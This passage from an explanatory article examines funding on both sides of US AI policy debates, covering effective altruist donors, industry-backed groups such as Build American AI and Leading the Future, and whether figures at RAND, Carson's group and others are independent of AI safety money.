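Critics also disagree about what the donors' money has done. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, accused the movement's think tanks of using their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish line on China. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, complained to the New York Post that the same network was pushing doomerism that would make America "fall behind in the global AI race". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over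 A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes him, along with a claim by the Bull Moose Project that the donors had already spent $5.9 billion. If that total covers all their giving, much of it cannot have gone to AI, because Tuna and Moskovitz have given the largest share of their money to global health.

Industry pays for the other side, including Leamer's own group, Build American AI. The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants lighter regulation, and as a nonprofit it doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Leading the Future's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It still had $31.5 million in mid-2026 after passing $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*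 (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks political money through federal filings, describes networks of this type as moving money in ways that obscure its source. Beall's lobbying budget is tiny by comparison. But the industry's spending does not make RAND or Carson independent, and since Anthropic is among the donors to Carson's side, some industry money funds each side.

The claim to be independent of the AI safety movement is therefore true of the funding for Gladstone's commission, but false of RAND's AI work and Carson's group, which both openly take the movement's money. Outsiders cannot check whether it is true of the AI Policy Network. No documents support the stronger accusation that donors dictated what any of these people said. Congress could make it easier to check who takes the movement's money. Under the House disclosure rule as it stood in 2015, private witnesses would have to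 report a State Department grant but not $27 million from Open Philanthropy.
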